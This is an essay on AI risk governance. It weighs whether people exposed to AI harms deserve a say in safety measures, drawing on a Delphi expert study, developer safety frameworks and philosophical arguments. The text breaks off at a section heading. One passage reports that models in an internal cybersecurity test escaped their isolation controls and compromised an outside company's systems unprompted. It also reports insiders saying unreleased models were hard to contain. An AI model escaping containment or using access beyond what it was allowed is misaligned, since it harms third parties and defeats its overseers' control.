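# When the people exposed to AI risk have no say over its mitigation

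## Who bears AI risk and who decides how it is reduced

Artificial intelligence can harm people whether or not they use it. A hiring model can reject qualified applicants, and a highly capable general-purpose model could help someone attack a power grid. A mitigation, or safety measure, is anything that makes such harms less likely or less severe, including training methods, release limits, outside audits and laws. Exposed people, meaning those who would suffer the harm if a risk materialised, rarely choose these measures. The decision-makers are mainly frontier developers, which are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the regulators and standards bodies that write rules for them. Researchers, officials and campaigners disagree about whether exposed people should have a say. They also disagree about whether the say people already have, through consultations,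 citizens' assemblies or elections, changes which measures decision-makers choose.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the separation between those who bear AI risk and those who decide how it is reduced. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, members see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and may revise their own answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to simply follow the most senior member. The panel had 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The panel rated 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Members rated only the risks they knew something about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to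 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the panel rated seven kinds of actor on two five-point scales, one for vulnerability and one for responsibility for addressing the risk. Vulnerability meant how much an actor depends on or deals with AI, and how badly it would fare if the hazard struck. AI users and "affected stakeholders" were the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders feel the effects of AI decisions indirectly; MIT's *Affected Stakeholder* page gives the example of communities subject to automated decisions. Yet their median responsibility was only 2 to 3 on most risks. Developers of general-purpose models typically scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, which reflects lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation more than direct harm, and 4 to 5 for responsibility. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies)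 also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Firms that supply computing power, cloud services and data had a median vulnerability of about 2.

Agreement was strongest at the extremes. The researchers counted a rating as consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than half matched it exactly. Of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. One panellist disputed the general picture, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that makers held responsible for every stabbing will end up selling blunt knives, so users should carry more of the responsibility. Another wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

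The study's panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the risks fell below 5%. For dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or design weapons, the estimate dropped from 21.5% to 12%. If these estimates are even roughly right, it matters a great deal who chooses the mitigations and how.

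The Delphi study's catastrophe estimates may well be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe them as averages of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They warn that specialists tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than their peers. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar for catastrophe (800 million deaths, in one case) produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi study also counts a purely financial loss of $100bn as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than a million deaths. Its description of "pragmatic" mitigations was so short that panellists may have pictured quite different policies. These problems do little to weaken the finding about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, which would hold even if every catastrophe estimate were ten times too high.

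Two other limits matter more for that finding. First, the panel's responsibility score combined obligation (who ought to take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm), so it does not measure control. A regulator could score 5 because it ought to act, even if it had no legal power to do so. Second, the panel saw exposed people from the outside. Members qualified through two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions; having suffered harm from an AI system did not count. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities. Of those who gave a region, two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. One panellist noted that the category of "user" can obscure who is at risk. When a bank relies on a biased model, the user is the bank, not the applicant who is denied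 a loan.

### Where safety measures get chosen

Finding out who has control means looking at the points where somebody actually picks a measure. There are at least five.

The earliest is the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, for use in training. Some companies call it a constitution. The developer's staff write it, and management approves it. What the model will refuse to do, and for whom, largely originates in this document.

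Developers also set risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which they promise to add safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Early versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody would keep. They still criticize the company for evaluating itself. Anthropic (2026) lists three further revisions by the end of May,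 one of which changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Insiders and specialists carry out the checks on how AI companies handle risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's risk report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on how little the model adds to existing risks. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company judged Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own framework. In November, the company brought in outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This makes the assessments more independent, but the evaluators are there for their expertise in testing models, and nobody chose them to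 represent the people a model might harm.

Developers usually also decide whether to release a model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI itself sets. Governments sometimes intervene. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

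A model can also pose risks before its release. Frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models may never be released. Internal versions can also have fewer restraints than models on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. California, New York and the European Union now ask developers for plans and risk reports on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public still have too little information to measure or govern the risk.

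Legislators, regulators and members of standards committees then set laws and technical standards. Exposed people have an indirect say if they can vote for the legislators, but someone in Nairobi can't vote in California. Williams and Freund note that company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's frontier AI laws and for the European rules, so legislators now require some of what companies had already decided to do.

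Last, the deployer chooses the system's settings. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or benefits office, that builds an AI system into a product or service, or into its own work. It decides which filters to leave on, whether a person checks the system's refusals, and how people can appeal. Often it decides very little, and one of the Delphi panellists remarked that many firms switch on the bias detection that comes with their cloud platform and trust it to work. Still, the deployer is the decision-maker that an exposed person is most likely to be able to identify and complain to.

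### Exposure without a purchase

Customers who distrust a chatbot can stop paying for it, but this gives them little influence over a product on the market and none over a model that isn't for sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies, who told Axios that both have models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

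The sources are anonymous, and the report does not show what share of staff agrees with them. But neither company disputed the basic problem in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports an example in which models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The models had no instruction to target Hugging Face.

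The argument Mills describes, over whether to release such models, keep them in-house or stop building them, is about how much danger outsiders will live with. The people taking part are employees, executives and other AI researchers, but people who have never bought anything from either company are also exposed to the result.

### Why the decider may buy too little safety

Some employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety. This could happen without malice, simply because the costs of a safeguard fall on different people than its benefits do.

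Saeri and colleagues call this split between exposure and responsibility moral hazard, and note that it also occurs in aviation and nuclear power. Economists mostly use that term for cases where someone takes more risk because an arrangement, such as an insurance policy or an expected bailout, shifts the loss to another party. The term externality fits better because it covers harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who decides, whether or not any arrangement exists between them. The difference matters in practice because an insurer worried about moral hazard can send an inspector or make the customer pay the first part of each claim, while a bystander to an AI risk has no contract to change.

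Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $50m and cuts the chance of a $10bn harm from 2% to 1%. The expected loss to society falls from $200m to $100m, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and the public would bear the rest, the developer's expected saving is only $10m, so it declines. On these figures, it would buy the safeguard only if it bore more than half of the harm.

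Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to adopt safeguards, because a safeguard that delays a product loses the developer ground to competitors, on top of the money spent on it. Saeri and colleagues make this point about the whole industry, noting that everyone shares the benefit when one developer slows down. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment. Other pressures favor safeguards, including staff who object and customers who want a reliable product. A developer's share of the harm may also be larger than a tenth, but nobody has measured it.

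An externality does not by itself show that exposed people should have a say. A legislature could narrow the gap without consulting the public, using regulation, liability or compulsory insurance, the kinds of remedy Saeri and colleagues discuss. But someone had to choose the $10bn figure in the example, and someone has to decide which harms count, what they are worth, and whether a 1% chance is low enough to accept. Exposed people may answer those questions quite differently from developers or economists, and more technical knowledge would not settle all of the disagreement.

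### How much say, and did it change anything?

"Having a say" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to casting a binding vote. IAP2, an international association of people who run public participation, publishes a widely used five-level scale of participation.

| Level | What the decision-maker sets out to do | What it promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep them informed |
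| Consult | Collect feedback on an analysis, a set of options or a decision | To listen, and to report how the input affected the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout the process | To reflect their concerns in the options themselves |
| Collaborate | Share every stage, including the choice of the preferred option | To build in their advice as far as possible |
| Empower | Hand over the final decision | To carry out what they decide |

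IAP2 regards every level of its scale, not only the top, as legitimate for different goals, time frames and resources, and it emphasizes the promise that the decision-maker makes to the public at each level. At the consult level, the decision-maker promises to explain what the input changed. Many real consultations offer less, since in ordinary use a consultation is just a call for comments that the decision-maker is free to ignore. At the collaborate level, the decision-maker promises to incorporate advice "to the maximum extent possible" (IAP2, 2022), but also judges what is possible.

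Government agencies rarely empower the public fully because, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* explains, they generally may not delegate their authority to decide. A private company can delegate that authority, according to the same document. An AI developer could therefore, at least in principle, bind itself to a public decision on some question where a regulator could not.

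The scale rates what a decision-maker offers, though, and an offer is not a result. A modest consultation might change a rule, and an elaborate partnership might change nothing. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, ran into this when they used the scale to classify three governments' consultations on AI, and they asked a separate question about whether each government gave evidence of having used the feedback. Influence, in the strict sense, is the difference between the measure a decision-maker chose and the one it would have chosen without the input. Nobody can observe the second of those. Four questions get reasonably close:

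1. Did anyone record the input, so that others can compare it with the outcome?
2. Did it differ from what the decision-maker already planned?
3. Did the decision-maker adopt it?
4. Did anyone then carry it out?

The second question matters most. A company that asks the public whether its model should be honest, hears "yes" and announces an honest model has adopted the input without being influenced by it. The fourth question identifies promises that a company makes and later drops. Going by Beaumont's reporting, OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra does well on all four: the company acknowledged the concerns, they ran against a planned release, and it held the model back, although the concerns came from its own researchers.

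The test can overstate or understate the public's influence. Input may coincide with a lawsuit or bad press that would have produced the same change anyway. A decision-maker may also quietly drop a plan because it expects an outcry, so the public's influence leaves no record. A clear "no" to the second or third question is still strong evidence that a particular exercise changed little.

There are five competing positions on what should be done. The first is that people exposed to a risk are owed a say in it, because it is unfair for one party to decide and profit while another bears the risk. Others hold that safety decisions belong with specialists and accountable regulators. A third group wants citizens chosen by lot to hear the evidence and set limits within which the experts work. A fourth proposes that AI companies ask the public directly and build the answers into their models. Finally,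 some critics think consultation changes nothing unless the people exposed have the power to force a decision.

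## The case that people exposed to a risk are owed a say in it

The argument that exposed people are owed a say comes mostly from philosophers thinking about factories, traffic and nuclear power. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, supplied much of its vocabulary. His *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts the people involved in any risk into three roles: those it could harm, those who benefit from it, and those who decide about it.

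One person can hold several roles at once. A mountaineer decides to take a risk, is exposed to it and benefits from it. A patient whose hospital has chosen a new surgical tool is exposed and benefits, but doesn't decide. People usually justify exposing someone to a risk by saying that she chose it or gets something in return. Neither justification works for someone who is exposed but neither decides nor benefits, which makes hers the hardest case. It is worse still if the decision-maker profits from her exposure. Hansson and Hermansson wrote seven questions for finding such cases, which *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies to nuclear power. The questions include how far exposed people benefit, how far they decide on their own exposure, and whether the decision-maker gains from it. The "affected stakeholders" in the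 Delphi ratings, who are highly vulnerable and have little responsibility, come close to the hardest case, although many of them presumably benefit from AI too.

Standard risk analysis can obscure the problem because it adds up everyone's gains and losses. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the health risks. The factory's neighbours bear all of those risks but get a much smaller share of the benefits. Hansson instead starts from a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to have other people put your health or property at risk. Anyone who wants to expose a person to a risk must then justify exposing that person in particular, and it isn't enough that the risk is worth taking overall. By this standard, the developer of a hiring model can't justify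 exposing an applicant to wrongful rejection by showing how much time the model saves employers.

### Dependence without harm

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, apply Hansson's roles to AI. They point out that an exposed person who can't decide depends on someone who can, and that this dependence puts her at risk of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to make decisions about her and doesn't have to answer to her. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The man still isn't free, because his master could change his mind at any time. If that is right, exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even if the risk never turns into harm.

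The main example in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) is a company that runs self-driving taxis in a suburb. The paper describes how some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's experimental cars and threw rocks at them. One resident complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

| Party | Decides | Benefits | Could be hurt |
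|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Only whether to ride | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian | No | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Developer | How the car drives | Yes | Only financially |
| Operator | Where and when the cars run | Yes | Only financially |
| Regulator | Whether the cars may use the roads | No | No |

The same software error in a self-driving car could injure a passenger or a pedestrian. The passenger depends on the company that runs the car, but Douglas and colleagues don't call this domination, because she chose to get in and the company is accountable to her. The pedestrian made no such choice and can stop the cars only by campaigning to make them illegal. Within the limits of traffic law, the company runs them as it sees fit. On their account, the company therefore dominates the pedestrian, even if its cars have a perfect safety record.

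Douglas and colleagues treat the developer and the operator as one company. If they are separate firms, the pedestrian depends on both, much as a loan applicant depends on both the bank and the developer of its model. Everyone also depends on the regulator, which distributes benefits and risks among the others without sharing in either. In Arizona, having a regulator did little to help the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm report that companies had moved their tests there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and that no one was required to consult the people living nearby.

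Douglas and colleagues think a developer dominates people when it fails in its ethical responsibilities to reduce the risk, explain its decisions and accept blame, and that meeting these responsibilities can prevent the domination. This seems too easy, because a master who takes his duties seriously is still a master. For Maheshwari and Nyholm, domination depends on whether the decision-maker *could* impose risks at will and with impunity, however well it behaves now. On this view, a voluntary safety policy gives exposed people little protection if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

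Philosophers also disagree about what kind of outside control is enough. Douglas and colleagues use the political theorist Frank Lovett's definition, on which power is arbitrary to the extent that effective, publicly known rules don't constrain it. Maheshwari and Nyholm follow Philip Pettit, who calls power arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it. Suppose experts write a strict law on self-driving cars and the police enforce it well. On Lovett's definition, a pedestrian is no longer dominated, even though nobody consulted her, while on Pettit's she also needs some control over the law. The argument from domination therefore supports giving exposed people a say only if Pettit is right. Otherwise, it supports good regulation.

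### Having a say because a decision affects you

The all-affected principle reaches the same conclusion without relying on domination. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, which is that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. Fung and Gray, who edited a volume on the principle, present it as an alternative to the usual starting point of democratic theory, a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. This makes it attractive for AI, since a model also affects people outside the state that regulates its developer.

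The principle is too broad. If two people apply for the same job, one applicant's decision to accept it affects the other, who still has no claim to vote on it. Jonker, in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, defends a narrower "Participation Principle", which requires that the people affected by a decision's risky outcomes take part in that decision. The right Hansson proposes explains why risk might make the difference. The successful applicant takes nothing that belonged to the other, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model puts other people's health and property at risk.

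An AI developer that accepted the principle would have to work out whom each safety decision affects, give those people a part in it, and decide how much say each of them gets. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways to weight votes. One makes a person's vote proportional to how much the decision affects her, so job applicants might outvote employers on how a hiring model handles appeals. Whoever measures those effects would then have a lot of power. Another gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like, which avoids the measuring but favours people with the time to follow what is being decided.

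### Fiorino's three reasons

Daniel Fiorino was an adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency when he began asking who should decide about pollution and toxic waste. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), he argued that agencies should treat people as citizens rather than subjects. A year later, he gave three reasons for letting the public take part in risk decisions, which he called normative, substantive and instrumental. The three reasons have quite different implications for an AI developer.

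The normative reason for giving people a say is that leaving risk decisions to experts conflicts with democratic ideals. A toxicologist or a machine-learning engineer has no special authority on the value questions in these decisions. A developer persuaded by this would put those questions to the public, even if it expected the public's answers to be no better than its own staff's.

The substantive reason is that lay people's judgments about risk can be as sound as experts', and sometimes sounder. For example, people who claim disability benefits know which documents are hard to get, and a team testing a model that assesses claims may not think to ask about them. To act on this reason, the developer would need to find people with the relevant knowledge early enough to change the design. But it wouldn't need to give them any power, and a random sample of the public could be the wrong group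 to ask.

The instrumental reason is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and easier to carry out. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business applies this reason to the current protests against data centres, warning that other industries learned, often late, that shutting out affected communities leads to conflict, delay and long-term damage to their reputations. This is probably the reason most likely to persuade a company, but it is a poor guide to who is owed a say. A town can delay a data centre, but the people whom an AI-assisted cyberattack might harm are scattered across the world and can't delay a model's release. A developer that consulted people only for this reason would favour those who can obstruct it and listen least to the people who depend on it most.

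### If everyone must consent, nothing is permitted

A right not to be exposed to risk seems to forbid ordinary activities. If imposing a risk requires the consent of everyone exposed, any one of them can stop a neighbor from driving through town or lighting a coal fire. Hansson accepts this objection and no longer requires actual consent. He also rejects hypothetical consent, the idea that a risk is acceptable if reasonable people would agree to it. Reasonable people use different rules for choosing under uncertainty, and nobody has shown that they would all agree to the same terms.

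His alternative is to ask what could override the right. He reaches an answer by proposing a rule, finding what is wrong with it and repairing it:

1. A greater benefit must outweigh the risk. This allows the Swedish factory to sacrifice its neighbours.
2. The greater benefit must go to the exposed person herself. This bans nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for her.
3. Alternatively, she may share the risk with others in a practice that benefits her. This permits driving, but it lets people exchange only risks of the same kind.
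4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Now she can live near a factory whose product you use, while you live near one whose product she uses. But the rule would also permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than outside society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of its advantages.

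A developer who argues that AI will do humanity more good than harm meets only the first rule. To meet the fifth, it would have to show that a farmer who never uses its models gains from the way the world develops AI, and that her share of the gains is fair compared with its shareholders' share. This is much harder than meeting the first rule, but not impossible. *Gain-of-Function Research* considers the fifth rule for research on dangerous pathogens, where a few laboratories can likewise put people at risk who have no connection with them.

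The reply answers the consent objection, but it doesn't show that exposed people should have a say, because the fifth rule doesn't require one. A wise and fair-minded official could design an equitable system without asking anybody. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add that the system must not involve domination. This brings back a milder version of the objection, since someone who throws a frisbee in a crowded park also puts strangers at risk without asking them. They answer that such cases may involve a little domination, but that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. That is plausible for frisbees, but people disagree about both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI, so it matters who weighs them.

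Philosophers haven't settled whether a general right against risk can be defended. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to defend it, either counting only risks above some threshold as violations or allowing violations but requiring compensation for each one, and finds serious practical problems with both. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to defend the right by rethinking what a risk is. The case for a say requires less than either side assumes, because a person can be entitled to challenge a decision without being entitled to block it.

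### A model used everywhere affects everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the all-affected principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, and that depends on who takes part. To avoid this, Goodin included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone on nearly every question. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) embraces this result, arguing that an ideal world would have no limit on who can vote, though it would still limit what voters may decide. Critics object that a principle that includes everybody can't distinguish one democratic group from another, which is what people wanted it to do.

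It is harder to say who is affected by some decisions than by others. A benefits office that uses a model to assess claims can list its claimants. A developer that releases a model capable of helping someone cause a pandemic exposes the whole world, so the boundary is clear, but asking eight billion people is a practical difficulty. Some reformers propose a global assembly in response. The boundary is hardest to draw in cases between these two. How a chatbot answers medical questions, for example, affects its users, their families and their doctors, in dozens of countries and to very different degrees. Even in these cases some people are clearly affected, just as a factory's neighbours are affected by its smoke even if nobody can name the street where it stops mattering.

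### Future people can't be asked

Some of the people whom AI may harm don't exist yet, so no procedure can include them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, denies that this is a problem for the all-affected principle, because nothing people do now can affect those who will live several generations from now. A well-known argument for views of this kind is that a major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, the people alive are different individuals from those who would have lived under another policy, so none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

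But the same argument would excuse a nuclear waste store that leaks in the year 2300. Most people conclude that leaving a poisoned world behind is wrong even if no particular person can complain of it. A simpler reply is that much AI risk isn't that distant. The Delphi panel was asked about catastrophes by 2030, and nearly everyone who would suffer one is already alive, though the children among them can't vote.

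The argument supports protection instead of a say for people who can't take part. One of Hansson and Hermansson's seven questions is whether some exposed people can't be informed or included. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand use their approach to turn the nuclear industry's general commitment to protecting future generations into a duty on policymakers and power companies to minimise the risk. An AI developer could owe future people extra caution about irreversible harms. It could also appoint someone to speak for them, but they could never dismiss that representative, so they wouldn't have control in Pettit's sense.

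### Consent, a vote, a hearing or compensation

Requiring consent gives each person a veto. This suits cases where a company can leave out one person without changing anything for the others, such as a trial of an AI therapist. Even in these cases, the value of consent depends on the relationship between the parties, as *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* argues, because some relationships leave people much less room to reflect. Someone clicking through a chatbot's terms of service has very little room to reflect, and can't consent on behalf of bystanders. For risks that everyone shares, Hansson's objection to consent is decisive.

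Compensation deals with an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and one of Hansson and Hermansson's questions is whether it could help. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that people may see a payment for accepting risk as a bribe, and suggest that benefits in kind may work better. Maheshwari and Nyholm raise the deeper objection that someone can take the money and remain just as dependent on the decision-maker as before. Liability, which pays people after they are hurt, also leaves them dependent, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay it. Compensation may well be owed, but it can't replace a say in the decision.

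A vote gives people a share in the decision itself, and the all-affected principle supports it most directly. Of the five mechanisms Fiorino surveyed in 1990 (public hearings, initiatives, surveys, negotiated rule making and citizens' review panels), only the initiative, a ballot on a law citizens have proposed, lets the public at large decide. But a vote doesn't guarantee what Hansson wants. If nine people in ten benefit from a model and the tenth bears the risk, an equal vote will probably go against the tenth and leave her as exposed as before. Weighted votes or limits on what a majority may impose could protect her, but it would be difficult to settle who sets the weights and limits.

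A hearing gives her a chance to object and propose something else. Rowe and Frewer, in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, distinguish consultation, in which information flows only from the public to the organiser, from participation, in which it flows both ways. Neither ends domination if the organiser can ignore what the public says. Maheshwari and Nyholm want exposed people to be able to contest a risk, make their own demands and hold the decision-maker to account, although they leave open what procedure would achieve this. Of the four remedies, the argument as a whole best supports a hearing with these powers. An AI developer would have to publish its proposed safeguards before release, answer objections from the people exposed, and accept that an outside body could send the decision back.

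## The case for leaving decisions to experts and accountable regulators

Air passengers don't design aircraft, and patients don't run drug trials. Regulators must approve an aircraft or a drug before a company can sell it, and they can order it out of use later. If the product hurts someone, a court can make the company pay. Saeri and colleagues note that many fields divide responsibility for safety this way. On this view, the trouble with AI is that the equivalent institutions are weak or missing. The remedy is to build them, and consulting everyone would be a poor substitute.

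Even capable people can't study everything that could kill them. An airline passenger would have to learn about aerodynamics, lifts, tap water, anaesthetics and much else. A specialist agency does that learning once for everybody, including people who would never come to a meeting. An agency is also easier to hold accountable. If it approves a dangerous drug, ministers and judges can demand its reasons, but if a company attributes a decision to 3,000 survey respondents, nobody in particular has to answer for it. And if Lovett is right that effective, publicly known rules are enough to prevent domination, strict regulation removes one of the main reasons for giving exposed people a say.

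But medicine leaves less to experts than the comparison suggests. Patients must consent before they join a trial, and US rules require the trial's review board to include at least one member whose main concerns aren't scientific.

### Himmelreich's five objections

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, wrote one of the most prominent defences of this view for AI, *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). Himmelreich opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

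Himmelreich thinks the call for participation has weak grounds. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out his reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI* before criticising it. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if AI added coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a shared system of cooperation, but Himmelreich argues that it adds none of these. A court that uses a risk score was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the system. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in digital societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. They call this coercion in a broader sense, even if no single application adds any.

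That reply supports some kind of public control over AI, which Himmelreich accepts, but it doesn't show that the public should decide the details. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and few of them want a vote on the design of its transformers. Himmelreich's argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon than for a hiring model, which takes over a decision that employers were already making. In the weapon case, much of the new danger comes from the model itself, and it reaches people who have no connection with the developer.

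Himmelreich also considers participation redundant, because it overlaps with how democracies already govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer that laws leave many questions open. If a legislature required watermarks on everything a generative model produces, it wouldn't have decided whether companies may replace their translators with watermarked software. A legislature may also pass a law while paying little attention to the people affected. Himmelreich could reply that legislatures often leave questions open on purpose. This is less convincing where lawmakers let developers set their own risk thresholds, since voters' representatives have then handed the choice to the company.

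The objection that participation is a burden is harder to answer. Taking part requires time, money, social connections and the freedom to organise, and the most marginalised people have the least of these. Wielinga and Buijsman largely concede the danger. They cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares some requests for excluded groups' help to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. They suggest paying participants, and involving them more in governing AI systems than in designing them, because design takes more work. They think it is unfair to ask people who can't take part effectively, such as some benefit claimants who are unable to work, and that officials must find another way to represent them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends indirect democratic oversight for similar reasons, but adds that people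 could contest an AI system's decisions more directly than they can contest a bureaucracy's.

Himmelreich argues that participation is also "morally myopic" because it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. For instance, a panel of chatbot users might ask for fewer refusals and forget about people who could be stalked with an unrestricted chatbot's help. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting alone won't protect minorities, and they want oppressed groups in particular to have effective representation. That helps groups already known to be at risk but not people nobody has thought of, though experts overlook people too.

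Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call for it. If a hiring model discriminates, applicants need the discrimination to stop, and a vote may not achieve that. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gave oppressed groups real weight would probably help, though they allow that something else might work better. More fundamentally, they reply that being heard matters whatever the outcome. They point to a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of small groups. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm didn't have this effect. Perhaps people value having a say for its own sake, or perhaps they looked at the alternatives and found nothing better. Either way,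 a company could make people feel fairly treated without changing any safeguards, which should worry anyone who cares about whether participants have influence.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés want to involve representative groups with real power rather than everybody. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common sceptical arguments but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency could become more democratic by publishing the reasons for its decisions, answering to elected politicians and letting people appeal.

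### Ombudsmen and campaigners as stand-ins

If exposed people are too busy or too ill to take part, someone else could act for them. A person whom the welfare office wrongly turns away may know that something has gone wrong but often needs legal or technical help to prove it. In the Netherlands, city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city and can investigate the city, which has to cooperate. Civil society organisations have no such authority and rely on research, policy briefs and campaigns.

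De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried involving both in a safety analysis of Avola, a tool used by one Dutch city. Avola turns the written rules on benefits into software that caseworkers consult when deciding whether someone qualifies. The city describes it in a public algorithm register that lists 18 systems in use. Eight people from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations mapped who controls what around the tool and what information reaches them. The method comes from industrial safety and treats accidents as failures of control, not just of parts. The maps revealed hazards that the register alone did not, including denied benefits, deteriorating performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions.

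Eight people in one city is a small sample, and the researchers recruited neither claimants nor the tool's developers. An ombudsman also answers to the council rather than to claimants, and usually recommends changes instead of ordering them. Even so, a claimant may gain more from an ombudsman who can question officials for months than from a seat on a panel that meets twice. The arrangement works because a city council gave the ombudsman a mandate over the city, but no ombudsman has such a mandate over a frontier developer.

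### How Britain put a number on tolerable risk

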